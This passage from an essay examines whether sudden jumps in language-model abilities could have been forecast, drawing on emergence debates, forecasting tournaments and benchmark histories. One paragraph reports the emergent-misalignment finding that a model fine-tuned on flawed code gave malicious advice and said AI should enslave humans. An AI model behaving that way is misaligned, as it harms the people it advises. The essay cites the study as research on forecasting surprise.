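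This is a good reply to anyone who says that emergence doesn't matter, but it does little to rebut the claim that jumps are predictable, because people could still use a smooth measure to predict a sudden change in the strict one. Wei acknowledged that a smooth measure would be very significant if it let people predict exact-match scores, but wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His own paper had shown that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models too small to score above chance, but nobody had been able to use this to predict when the scores would rise.

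Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. Wei's example is a task in which models convert words from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. The loss on that task has a large kink that nobody could have predicted from the earlier points. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, for models at different stages of training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all started to improve only once the model's general training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* also reports jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense, using a measure based on probabilities.

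The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. Their formula divides the total rise in score by the size of a typical step. For four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result, 8.5, is below their threshold for emergence, although most people would call a rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

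Schaeffer later helped to identify a further difficulty in predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 35 per cent and the others 25, 20 and 20, it scores a point. If it gives the correct answer 40 per cent but one wrong answer 45, it scores nothing, even though the correct answer's probability has risen. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. The paper suggests that scaling laws for wrong answers might be achievable, but it does not establish them.

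The metric argument explains many jumps, perhaps most of those in arithmetic, but fails for others. It also wrongly equates smoothness with predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the large models existed. To make a forecast, a researcher has to choose the measure, fit a curve to the small models' results and state the predicted result for the large model before anyone trains it. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, says that nobody knew how to predict where the jump would come.

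### How far prediction has come

Since then, several groups have tried to predict jumps in performance. The value of their results depends on whether they committed to a forecast before they knew the outcome. Testing a method on old data is useful, but the researcher already knows which tasks showed jumps and can adjust the method, perhaps unconsciously, until it works.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models rather than training their own. They found that three weighted combinations of scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict scores on a harder task from those combinations. Using only the 47 weaker models, they could predict the scores of the 30 stronger ones quite accurately on tasks that Wei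 and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions based on the computing power used in training were much less accurate.

All of this was done in hindsight, and in the arithmetic tests they had to exclude more of the better models because the usual group already did too well. But they published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them on future models. By September they had 20, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and they report that the predictions held up. This is evidence of foresight, but it is limited because the method predicts a new model's score on one task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Someone has to train and test the model first, or forecast the ordinary scores some other way.

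*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* comes closer to the original problem because its small models all score near chance, though its main tests were also run after the capabilities had appeared. In the best cases, its fine-tuning method accurately predicted the performance of models trained with four times as much computation. The step between the two largest GPT-3 models was about 13-fold, so even this method might not have predicted the jump in addition accuracy.

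In more recent work covering far more models, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a model can do on a benchmark after the usual further training, given the computation spent on its initial training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve, called a capability boundary, that 98 per cent of models should fall below. They fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. If the boundary still holds, about 2 per cent of the newer models should exceed it.

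On four benchmarks of knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, more new models scored above the boundary than the target allowed, and there was a smaller drift on a test of following instructions. The clearest miss came early, when a boundary fitted to models released by June 2024 was tested on models from the following three months. Someone who relied on that boundary would have underestimated what models could soon do in mathematics.

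These tests were also retrospective. Zhang and colleagues already had the later results when they designed the method, and they sorted the models by date. They checked each boundary only within the range of computing power that the older models had covered, so they didn't test whether it holds for larger training runs. Including computing power also improved the predictions less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the boundary's error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power.

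The strictest tests so far use much smaller models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) studied when an ability appears during one training run, rather than how large a model must be to have it. The ability is copying a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Zeb Marlow" appears once and "Zeb" appears again, the model should predict "Marlow". Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Howe used the appearance of that component as an early warning of the copying ability.

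In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the ability was already emerging. Before starting new runs, Howe predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

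Howe also looked for ways to break the rule and found two. In a language designed to make the alarm misleading, it went off in all 10 runs in which the ability could never appear, although combining it with a second signal fixed this. Changing how fast the model learned also changed the delay by a factor of more than two. A proportional rule, in which the alarm comes about 84 per cent of the way to the ability, then succeeded in all five new runs. Unlike most forecasts in this field, these were blind, but they concern tiny models and one named ability with a known early sign. Nobody had a comparable sign for three-digit addition in 2020, and nobody can watch for signs of an ability they haven't thought of.

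### How the wording grew stronger

By 2026, researchers could predict some jumps under some conditions, but the claim that jumps are unpredictable had spread well beyond the papers that first made it, often without mention of a method. The table compares several versions of the claim.

| Source | Wording | What the words commit the writer to |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Performance can "sometimes emerge quite unpredictably" | Some tasks jump |
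| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Not predictable "simply by extrapolating" | One method fails |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023 | "seemingly unforeseeable model scales" | Nobody, it seems, could have expected the size at which an ability appears |
| Bowman, 2023 | "largely *not* possible to predict" when skills appear | Hardly any method works |
| Interim safety report, 2024 | New capabilities "may emerge unexpectedly" | Some people may not expect them |
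| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Capabilities "can emerge unpredictably" | In some cases, no method would have worked |

Schaeffer and colleagues were summarising a view that they went on to attack, and they used "seemingly" to avoid endorsing it. The two 2022 papers could show that extrapolating from small models' scores would miss the scale at which an ability emerged without showing that the scale was unforeseeable. Replacing one word in a summary can turn a finding about extrapolation into a claim that nobody could have forecast the result.

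Bowman (2023), a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, wrote *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* for lawmakers and other readers outside the field. He carefully distinguishes predicting a model's loss from predicting its particular skills. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from small models that took about 0.1 per cent of the resources. But Bowman says that a laboratory which trains a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but not of which ones. This fairly summarizes what Ganguli and colleagues had found.

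His examples, however, concern when people found out what the model could do, rather than a failed extrapolation from small models. He says that GPT-3's few-shot learning on practical tasks appears to have been discovered only after training, and its chain-of-thought reasoning only several months after its release. Researchers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, but they may have predicted them beforehand. In the case of few-shot learning, OpenAI had tried the method on GPT-2 and says it trained GPT-3 to test whether the method would improve with scale.

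This is easily restated as a claim that the model surprised its designers, as Wladawsky-Berger's blog had already done in 2022. The designers' surprise doesn't show that no outsider could have known better, though readers will naturally assume it does. Developers may be surprised because they never ran an easy test, and outsiders sometimes run it instead, as hobbyists did in 2020.

Strong and weak versions of the claim have coexisted throughout, with no steady move toward stronger wording. The Stanford report called in-context learning unanticipated in 2021, a year before Wei and colleagues published their definition, and the interim safety report of 2024 used milder language than Bowman. Writers repeatedly take the conclusion from a technical paper and leave out the method to which it applied. Wei and colleagues did this themselves when they cited Ganguli and colleagues for the statement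 that certain tasks cannot be predicted ahead of time. This is partly excusable, because the statement also appears in that paper's introduction.

Texts from 2026 vary in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly when size or computation crosses a threshold, then reports that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. Howe writes that people widely treat emergent abilities as unpredictable, and presents this as a view to test. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a work on the theory of deep learning, sets the most demanding standard. It says that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, a change of prompt, separate analysis of easy and hard questions, and a check on the mechanism inside the model. A test that mixes easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold even if the model improves smoothly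 on both kinds.

### A jump without a larger model

The 2026 safety report would be hard to defend under the third of those checks, the change of prompt. It gives the step-by-step addition of large numbers as an example of a capability that emerges unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. In this example, the model can stay exactly the same while the user changes the question, but the description suggests that as models grow, they improve smoothly overall and suddenly at addition.

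That still counts as a surprise, since nobody is known to have predicted what such a prompt could do. But it is weak evidence that scale brings unpredictable jumps. Wei and colleagues report that writing out the steps helped models of 40 million parameters with eight-digit addition, once researchers had trained them to do it. A laboratory could have built a model of that size years before GPT-3. The ability depended on someone having the idea, which wasn't far-fetched, since children learn to add large numbers one column at a time.

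The example is also less general than it looks, since Akyürek and Akyürek found no such benefit for ordinary sums.

Officials would respond differently to these two kinds of jump. If abilities appear because models grow, the time to look for new ones is when a developer trains a larger model. If they appear because someone finds a better prompt, a model that passed its tests last year can become more capable without being changed, so testers need to test it again. Both concerns were reasonable, but the report uses an example of the second to illustrate the first. This suggests that the surprise came from something mysterious inside a growing model, when a tester could have found the ability in an afternoon.

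### The model that "learned" Bengali

The strongest versions of the claim reached the public through television. In April 2023, the American news programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google program had begun to work in Bengali after a few prompts, even though its developers had not trained it to know the language. Viewers could reasonably conclude that the program had learned a language from nothing and that no one could have foreseen this.

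Critics soon pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, the model they believed was in question. The paper, which Google had published a year earlier, lists Bengali as about 0.026 per cent of the training data. The data contained 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million were Bengali, more text than anyone could read in a year.

The false claim that PaLM was not trained on Bengali resembles a true one, that it was not trained to translate Bengali. PaLM was trained mainly to predict text, and it could learn something about the language that way without being taught to translate it. Changing the true claim into the false one made an interesting result seem miraculous.

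Other evidence suggests that the data mattered. Wei and colleagues found that answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and a model of at least 62 billion parameters. Earlier, GPT-2 had picked up a little French from text that OpenAI's filter missed. Someone who knew of that result and had read the PaLM paper would have expected the larger model to know some Bengali. They might still have been impressed by how much it knew, and it would have been fair to report that. But the claim that the model had never been trained on the language was wrong, and someone could have corrected it before the broadcast by checking a free document.

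### When a general forecast gets the credit

The meaning of "anticipated" can also shift in the opposite direction, so that people later count a forecast of general improvement as a forecast of one particular ability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, which Bowman correctly describes as one overall measure, and nobody could have worked out from it which exams the model would pass. But GPT-4 also did better than qualified people in many graduate and professional exams, and a careless reader could conclude that OpenAI had predicted those results from small models too.

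People can make a similar mistake with the metric argument. Quanta Magazine wrote that the work suggests the ability to add is gradual and predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the ability looked gradual on their measure, but they had not shown that anyone predicted it, or named a method that someone used before GPT-3 to say when it would add three-digit numbers reliably. The magazine also reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

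A useful test of a forecast is whether it would have lost any credit if the ability had failed to appear. WiC, a word-meaning benchmark on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing in 2020, is an example. Anyone who had forecast that larger models would improve in general could have dismissed this result, since GPT-3 had improved on many other tasks. Brown and colleagues offered a more specific explanation, that GPT-3 might have done poorly because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions.

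Two years later, PaLM scored above chance on WiC with the same left-to-right approach and 540 billion parameters. Enthusiasts for scale could fairly call this a success in a loose sense, because size had been enough after all. But their forecast that larger models would do better was also compatible with GPT-3's failure on WiC, so it barely counts as a prediction of PaLM's success. Brown and colleagues had at least made a claim about WiC that could turn out to be wrong. BIG-Bench shows how often this problem would arise. Bowman notes that scores on its 202 tasks tend to rise with scale overall, but scores on individual tasks may rise gradually, jump, stay level, fluctuate or get worse. "Larger models will do better" was a good forecast of the average, but it would have been equally good if a quite different set of tasks had improved.

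## Forecasts with numbers: where the surprise was real

Nobody is known to have published a probability for GPT-3's few-shot learning before May 2020, so no one can check how surprised people were. The record for later results is much better because several groups have asked forecasters for dated probabilities about AI since 2021. Some of the answers show that informed people considered a result beforehand and thought it very unlikely.

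### Surprise in bits

A forecaster's surprise at an event is

$$s = -\log_2 p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the bit. If $p$ was 50 per cent, the surprise is 1 bit, the same as when a fair coin lands heads. At 25 per cent it is 2 bits, like two heads in a row, and each further halving of $p$ adds another bit. Someone who gave the event no chance at all is infinitely surprised, which is a good reason never to write down a zero.

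The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, and about the top twelfth win gold. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists had estimated the chances of many future events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. The surprise was therefore $-\log_2 0.023$, or about 5.4 bits, for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the specialists.

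Both groups had thus considered the possibility of Olympiad gold by 2025 and judged it improbable, though the specialists gave it about a one-in-twelve chance. The Institute also published the probabilities for results on three benchmarks. The one not yet described, QuALITY, tests the reading of long passages.

| Result | Specialists' probability | Surprise | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise |
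|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

Bits can be added only for independent events, and these four results were not independent, because better language models raised them all together. Adding the bits anyway gives 9 for the specialists and 15 for the superforecasters, or odds of about 1 in 500 and 1 in 32,000, which greatly exaggerate how unlikely the combination was.

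A single large surprise doesn't prove an estimate wrong, as with the surgeon's 2 per cent warning. The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four results, which is stronger evidence against them. But the four results shared a cause, and that weakens the evidence.

Quoting only the Olympiad figure leaves out how the same forecasters did on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with known answers, on which superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply timid about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

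### Reading an interval

Most benchmark questions ask for a score, so forecasters answer with a range. A 90 per cent interval from 10 to 30 usually means a 5 per cent chance of a score below 10 and a 5 per cent chance of one above 30. If the score turns out to be 50, the surprise at a score above 30 is $-\log_2 0.05$, or 4.3 bits. The surprise at a score of 50 or higher is at least as large, but calculating it requires the forecaster's full distribution.

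Results should fall outside a good 90 per cent interval one time in ten, so a single miss means little. A median alone is even less useful for measuring surprise. The forecaster gives the result a 50 per cent chance of landing above it, so a result that does carries only 1 bit of surprise unless we also know how far above it the forecaster thought the score might go. If a news report says only that experts predicted 14 per cent and a model scored 33, the surprise could have been mild or enormous.

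### The model with 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions. The best model tested got 6.9 per cent right. Several university students also tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40 per cent, and one who had won three Olympiad gold medals got 90 per cent.

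Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40 per cent if the trend with size continued. Their published scores allow a rough reconstruction. As GPT-2 grew from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, its score rose from 5.4 to 6.9 per cent, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. Another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases:

$$1.5 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{26} \approx 10^{35}.$$

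A least-squares line through the scores of all four sizes of GPT-2 gives about $10^{36}$ instead. The slope is so shallow that changing one score by a tenth of a point can change the answer by a large factor.

On 30 June 2022, Google reported that Minerva, a model based on PaLM, had scored 50.3 per cent. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, its largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion. The smaller version had therefore passed 40 per cent with fewer than $10^{11}$ parameters, which means the extrapolation was wrong by a factor of about $10^{24}$.

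Calling this a failed prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues would be unfair, because they stated the assumption behind the figure, called such a model impractical and concluded that large gains would need "new algorithmic advancements". The gains did come from new methods, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't say which methods or when, so their conclusion was a weak forecast of Minerva.

Some of the evidence in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues was misleading. Models that wrote out a solution before answering did worse than models that answered immediately. A specialist who had read the chain-of-thought transcripts of 2020 and then this result had good reason to doubt that written steps would help with hard mathematics. But the paper also reported that extra training on mathematical text made a model of 0.1 billion parameters about as good as one 130 times larger. A careful reader could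 have seen in 2021 that the right training data could make up for a large difference in size.

### A contest that resolved on the right day

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. In August 2021, its forecasters began predicting the best score on each of four benchmarks for the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first predictions with the results.

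| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MMLU forecast was much closer than the MATH one, but both results fell outside the 90 per cent intervals. If the intervals had been sound and the benchmarks independent, the probability of two or more misses out of four would have been $1 - 0.9^4 - 4(0.1)(0.9^3)$, or about 5 per cent. The forecasters had expected models to pass 50 per cent on MATH only in 2025. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast, and someone had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

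Google published the Minerva result on the day the first forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked too optimistic, and a commentator could have written that mathematics was proving harder for AI than people had hoped. Forecasts need a deadline to be scored, but a single deadline can give a misleading picture when progress comes in one large step.

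Steinhardt considered three reasons the forecasts might simply have been poor: the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, the website limited how wide an interval people could enter, and the participants might have lacked skill. But he had also paid a well-regarded group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on its width. The actual score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026.

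Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance the MMLU result would have fallen inside his interval without the limit. He was about 90 per cent sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain part of the miss on MMLU, but hardly any of the miss on MATH.

### Why extending the line failed

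A model's score depends on its size, its training data, how developers train it, the prompt and how they choose a final answer. Hendrycks and colleagues varied size and drew a line through the results, in effect estimating how well a gigantic GPT-2 would do. For Minerva, Google started from a stronger model and trained it on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. The GPT-2 results contained no information about the combined effect of these changes.

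One remedy is to plot the best score by date, since that trend includes the effect of new methods. But in 2021 MATH was new and had no history to plot. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their introduction. Scores on LAMBADA had risen from 7.3 per cent to 49 per cent within a year. The reader thought that, by that standard, forecasters should have given even a score of 80 per cent on MATH more than a 5 per cent chance. The reader admitted to making this argument after the event, but forecasters could have used the LAMBADA figures, which were public long before the contest. A jump to 50 per cent was therefore more predictable than the forecasts suggest, though no one could have derived the date from one earlier benchmark.

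Extending trends can work well. Across the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than either a program that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. Those programs did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. They are less useful when a new technique arrives, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

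Forecasters can also try to predict the new techniques. In July 2022, knowing Minerva's result, Steinhardt registered forecasts for the following June and a list of the improvements he expected. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6 per cent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result of 86.4 per cent at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly.

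His reasons were fairly accurate too. He had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH from sources such as better ways of combining answers, better prompts and more mathematical training. By his count, the actual gain was 18 points. He attributed about 8 of those to training the model on its own correct written solutions, which he had considered only loosely, and 2 to more general training data, which he had forgotten. Two good forecasts over one year don't prove much, as he says himself, but they suggest that people can allow for changing methods in their forecasts once they have seen how much a new method can improve results.

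The experience also changed his view of the experts. In 2022 he had guessed from hallway conversations that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than Hypermind. A year later, the specialists in the Institute's tournament, who had given formal probabilities for modest rewards, looked better than the superforecasters. Claims such as "everyone in the field was astonished" usually rest on informal conversations like these.

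Some of the superforecasters' error may have come from missing recent news. At the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55 per cent, although Minerva had just reached 50. Steinhardt thinks they failed to allow for that result, perhaps because they ran out of time. Specialists may have seemed better at forecasting partly because they heard about it sooner.

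### The panels of 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's stated uncertainty, so "the experts predicted" is always a simplification.

In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in the competitive programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating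 progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

GPT-5.2 had solved only 5 problems on a test of 15. A model that could solve 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would still get five or more right about 5 per cent of the time, and the record is the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. According to a comment below the Institute's article, the four leading models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any of them, but a score of 33 per cent on 15 problems is weak evidence that AI coding had reached the level forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

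The panel's forecasts for longer software tasks have a firmer basis. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

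According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that result was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster predictions, with more than seven months to go. It had passed the public's median. It arrived early, but that is not enough to call it a large surprise, since a forecast for December allows for a jump in May. The 1.5 hours on record in April also understated what models could do by then, because METR has to test a model before it can publish a score.

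The same survey asked when a model would reach an 80 per cent horizon of 8 hours. The median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes $\log_2(8/1.5) \approx 2.4$ doublings. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that 50 per cent horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If 80 per cent horizons kept to that pace, they would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027, earlier than all three groups' median forecasts. In 2021, extrapolating the trend had itself greatly underestimated progress on MATH.

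In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated trends in two steps. They used release dates to predict how highly human judges would rate new models in head-to-head comparisons, then used those ratings to predict the models' scores on three tests of agents. They first checked the method on 38 existing models. They expected that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54 per cent. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models that spend more computation on each answer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was slightly too high.

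Some forecasts in this record were too high, though fewer than were too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure later revised to about 75 per cent. By contrast, *Hurtling through 2026*, from Planned Obsolescence, reports that a January forecast was too low by early March. Todd (2026) reviews a wider set of forecasts over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

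### Cyberattack: the right kind, the wrong date

People had foreseen AI systems skilled at breaking into computers well before 2026. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, listed cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous abilities published in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity as one of four risk categories. The highest risk level in that category described a model that could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without human help.

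These documents describe an ability quite precisely but give no probability or date. A company loses nothing by listing a danger that never arrives, so the list counts for little as a forecast. It does show that the company had considered the possibility, so its executives can hardly say later that no one had imagined it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published a trend in how fast models' cyber abilities were growing, which implied a level of ability for each future month. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. People had expected this kind of ability, but not so much of it so soon.

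Such an excess can be expressed as time. If an ability doubles every $d$ months and a new model reaches $k$ times the level on the trend, it has arrived $d \log_2 k$ months early. For example, if the doubling time were six months, a model at twice the expected level would be six months early, and one at four times the level would be a year early. For someone who has to repair a hospital's software before criminals get such a model, those months are the important quantity. Expressing the excess in bits would require a probability distribution around the trend, which a fitted line alone does not provide.

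Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit security flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, the ability was more foreseeable. A program that can find a fault in order to repair it can do much of what an attacker does, so anyone who expected rapid gains in coding had a reason to expect gains in attack as well. Taking Anthropic's account to mean that the ability was unforeseeable would repeat the mistake of readers of the Stanford report, who confused what GPT-3's makers had trained for with what anyone had anticipated.

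The same account helps explain why the date was wrong. The experts' median forecast for hard programming problems was too low, and Mythos Preview reached a time horizon in May that the panel had expected around December. If skill at attack comes from skill at software, people who underestimate a model's software skill will also underestimate its skill at attack. However, this is an inference from one company's explanation, and outsiders cannot inspect the training to confirm it.

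In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. They thought it plausible that general AI progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This range fairly described how little anyone knew, but hardly any outcome could contradict it. If they had given each possibility a probability, a government could have judged much better how far ahead of the trend to plan. Forecasters have begun to do this for the damage, if not for the ability itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel survey with questions about financial losses from cybercrime.

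### Asking before the result is out

Forecasting panels can only ask about results that someone has thought of. If no one thought of a result in advance, researchers can still record expectations after finding it and before publishing it.

Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers before announcing their 2025 results on emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned a language model to write code with hidden security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. The survey listed many possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who followed up the work in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), report that the surveyed researchers found the result highly unexpected.

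The finding concerns a model's behaviour rather than an ability, but the design would suit either. It avoids the problem in Fischhoff's experiments because the respondents do not know which outcome is real. Without the false entries, they would guess that a strange result was on the list because it had happened. The main weakness is that a rating of surprise is not a probability, so nobody can convert it to bits or compare it with the Olympiad forecasts. Asking respondents for a percentage would take no extra effort.

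Language models might one day help show what was foreseeable, since a model whose training data ends in 2024 has no information about 2025. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Given four candidate explanations of how an advance would come about, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model scored above 52.6 per cent, which is lower than the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering "no".

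The models also tended to expect advances later than they happened. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted November 2029 for a finding about painkillers that researchers had published by December 2025. Giving the models more of the earlier scientific literature improved their answers but didn't remove the problem. Still, a score near chance doesn't show that the advances were unforeseeable. Many of the yes-or-no questions were altered versions of real findings, so a model had to tell a true detail from a plausible false one. A human expert might do no better at that, for the same reason that no one forecast GPT-3's exact score in addition.

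AI systems do far better on ordinary questions about world events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested AI systems had matched superforecasters. Matching them is a mixed recommendation for predicting AI itself, because superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress have been too low for years.

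According to the same article, developers of these systems can give them a snapshot of past information and rerun an old question. Historians could use this method to estimate what a reader of the public record in 2019 should have expected of a much larger GPT-2. The test would be sound only if the underlying model's training data also ended by 2019. A current model's training data includes thousands of pages about GPT-3, and leaving those pages out of the snapshot does not remove their effect on the model's weights.

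## How much credit advocates of scaling are due

Unlike forecasting panels, which answer questions chosen by someone else and have all their answers published, individual commentators choose their own subjects, and most readers hear of a prediction only after it has come true. Several people who argued early that larger models would be far more capable have gained a reputation for foresight in this way. To deserve that reputation, they should have to fill in the same five blanks as people who claim that an ability was unforeseeable.

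Advocates of scaling share a belief called the scaling hypothesis. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, a model's error rate falls as a power law when developers use more computation. The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the errors fall. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that evidence could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong version doesn't predict exactly which abilities will emerge or when. Someone who holds only the strong version can expect surprising new abilities, but can't later claim to have foreseen particular ones, such as arithmetic or translation.

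### Two hundred guesses

Suppose 200 commentators each make one claim about AI that has a 2 per cent chance of coming true, and the claims are independent. The chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98 per cent, and on average four will be right. Each person who is right can point to a dated prediction that came true against odds of 49 to 1, even if all 200 were guessing.

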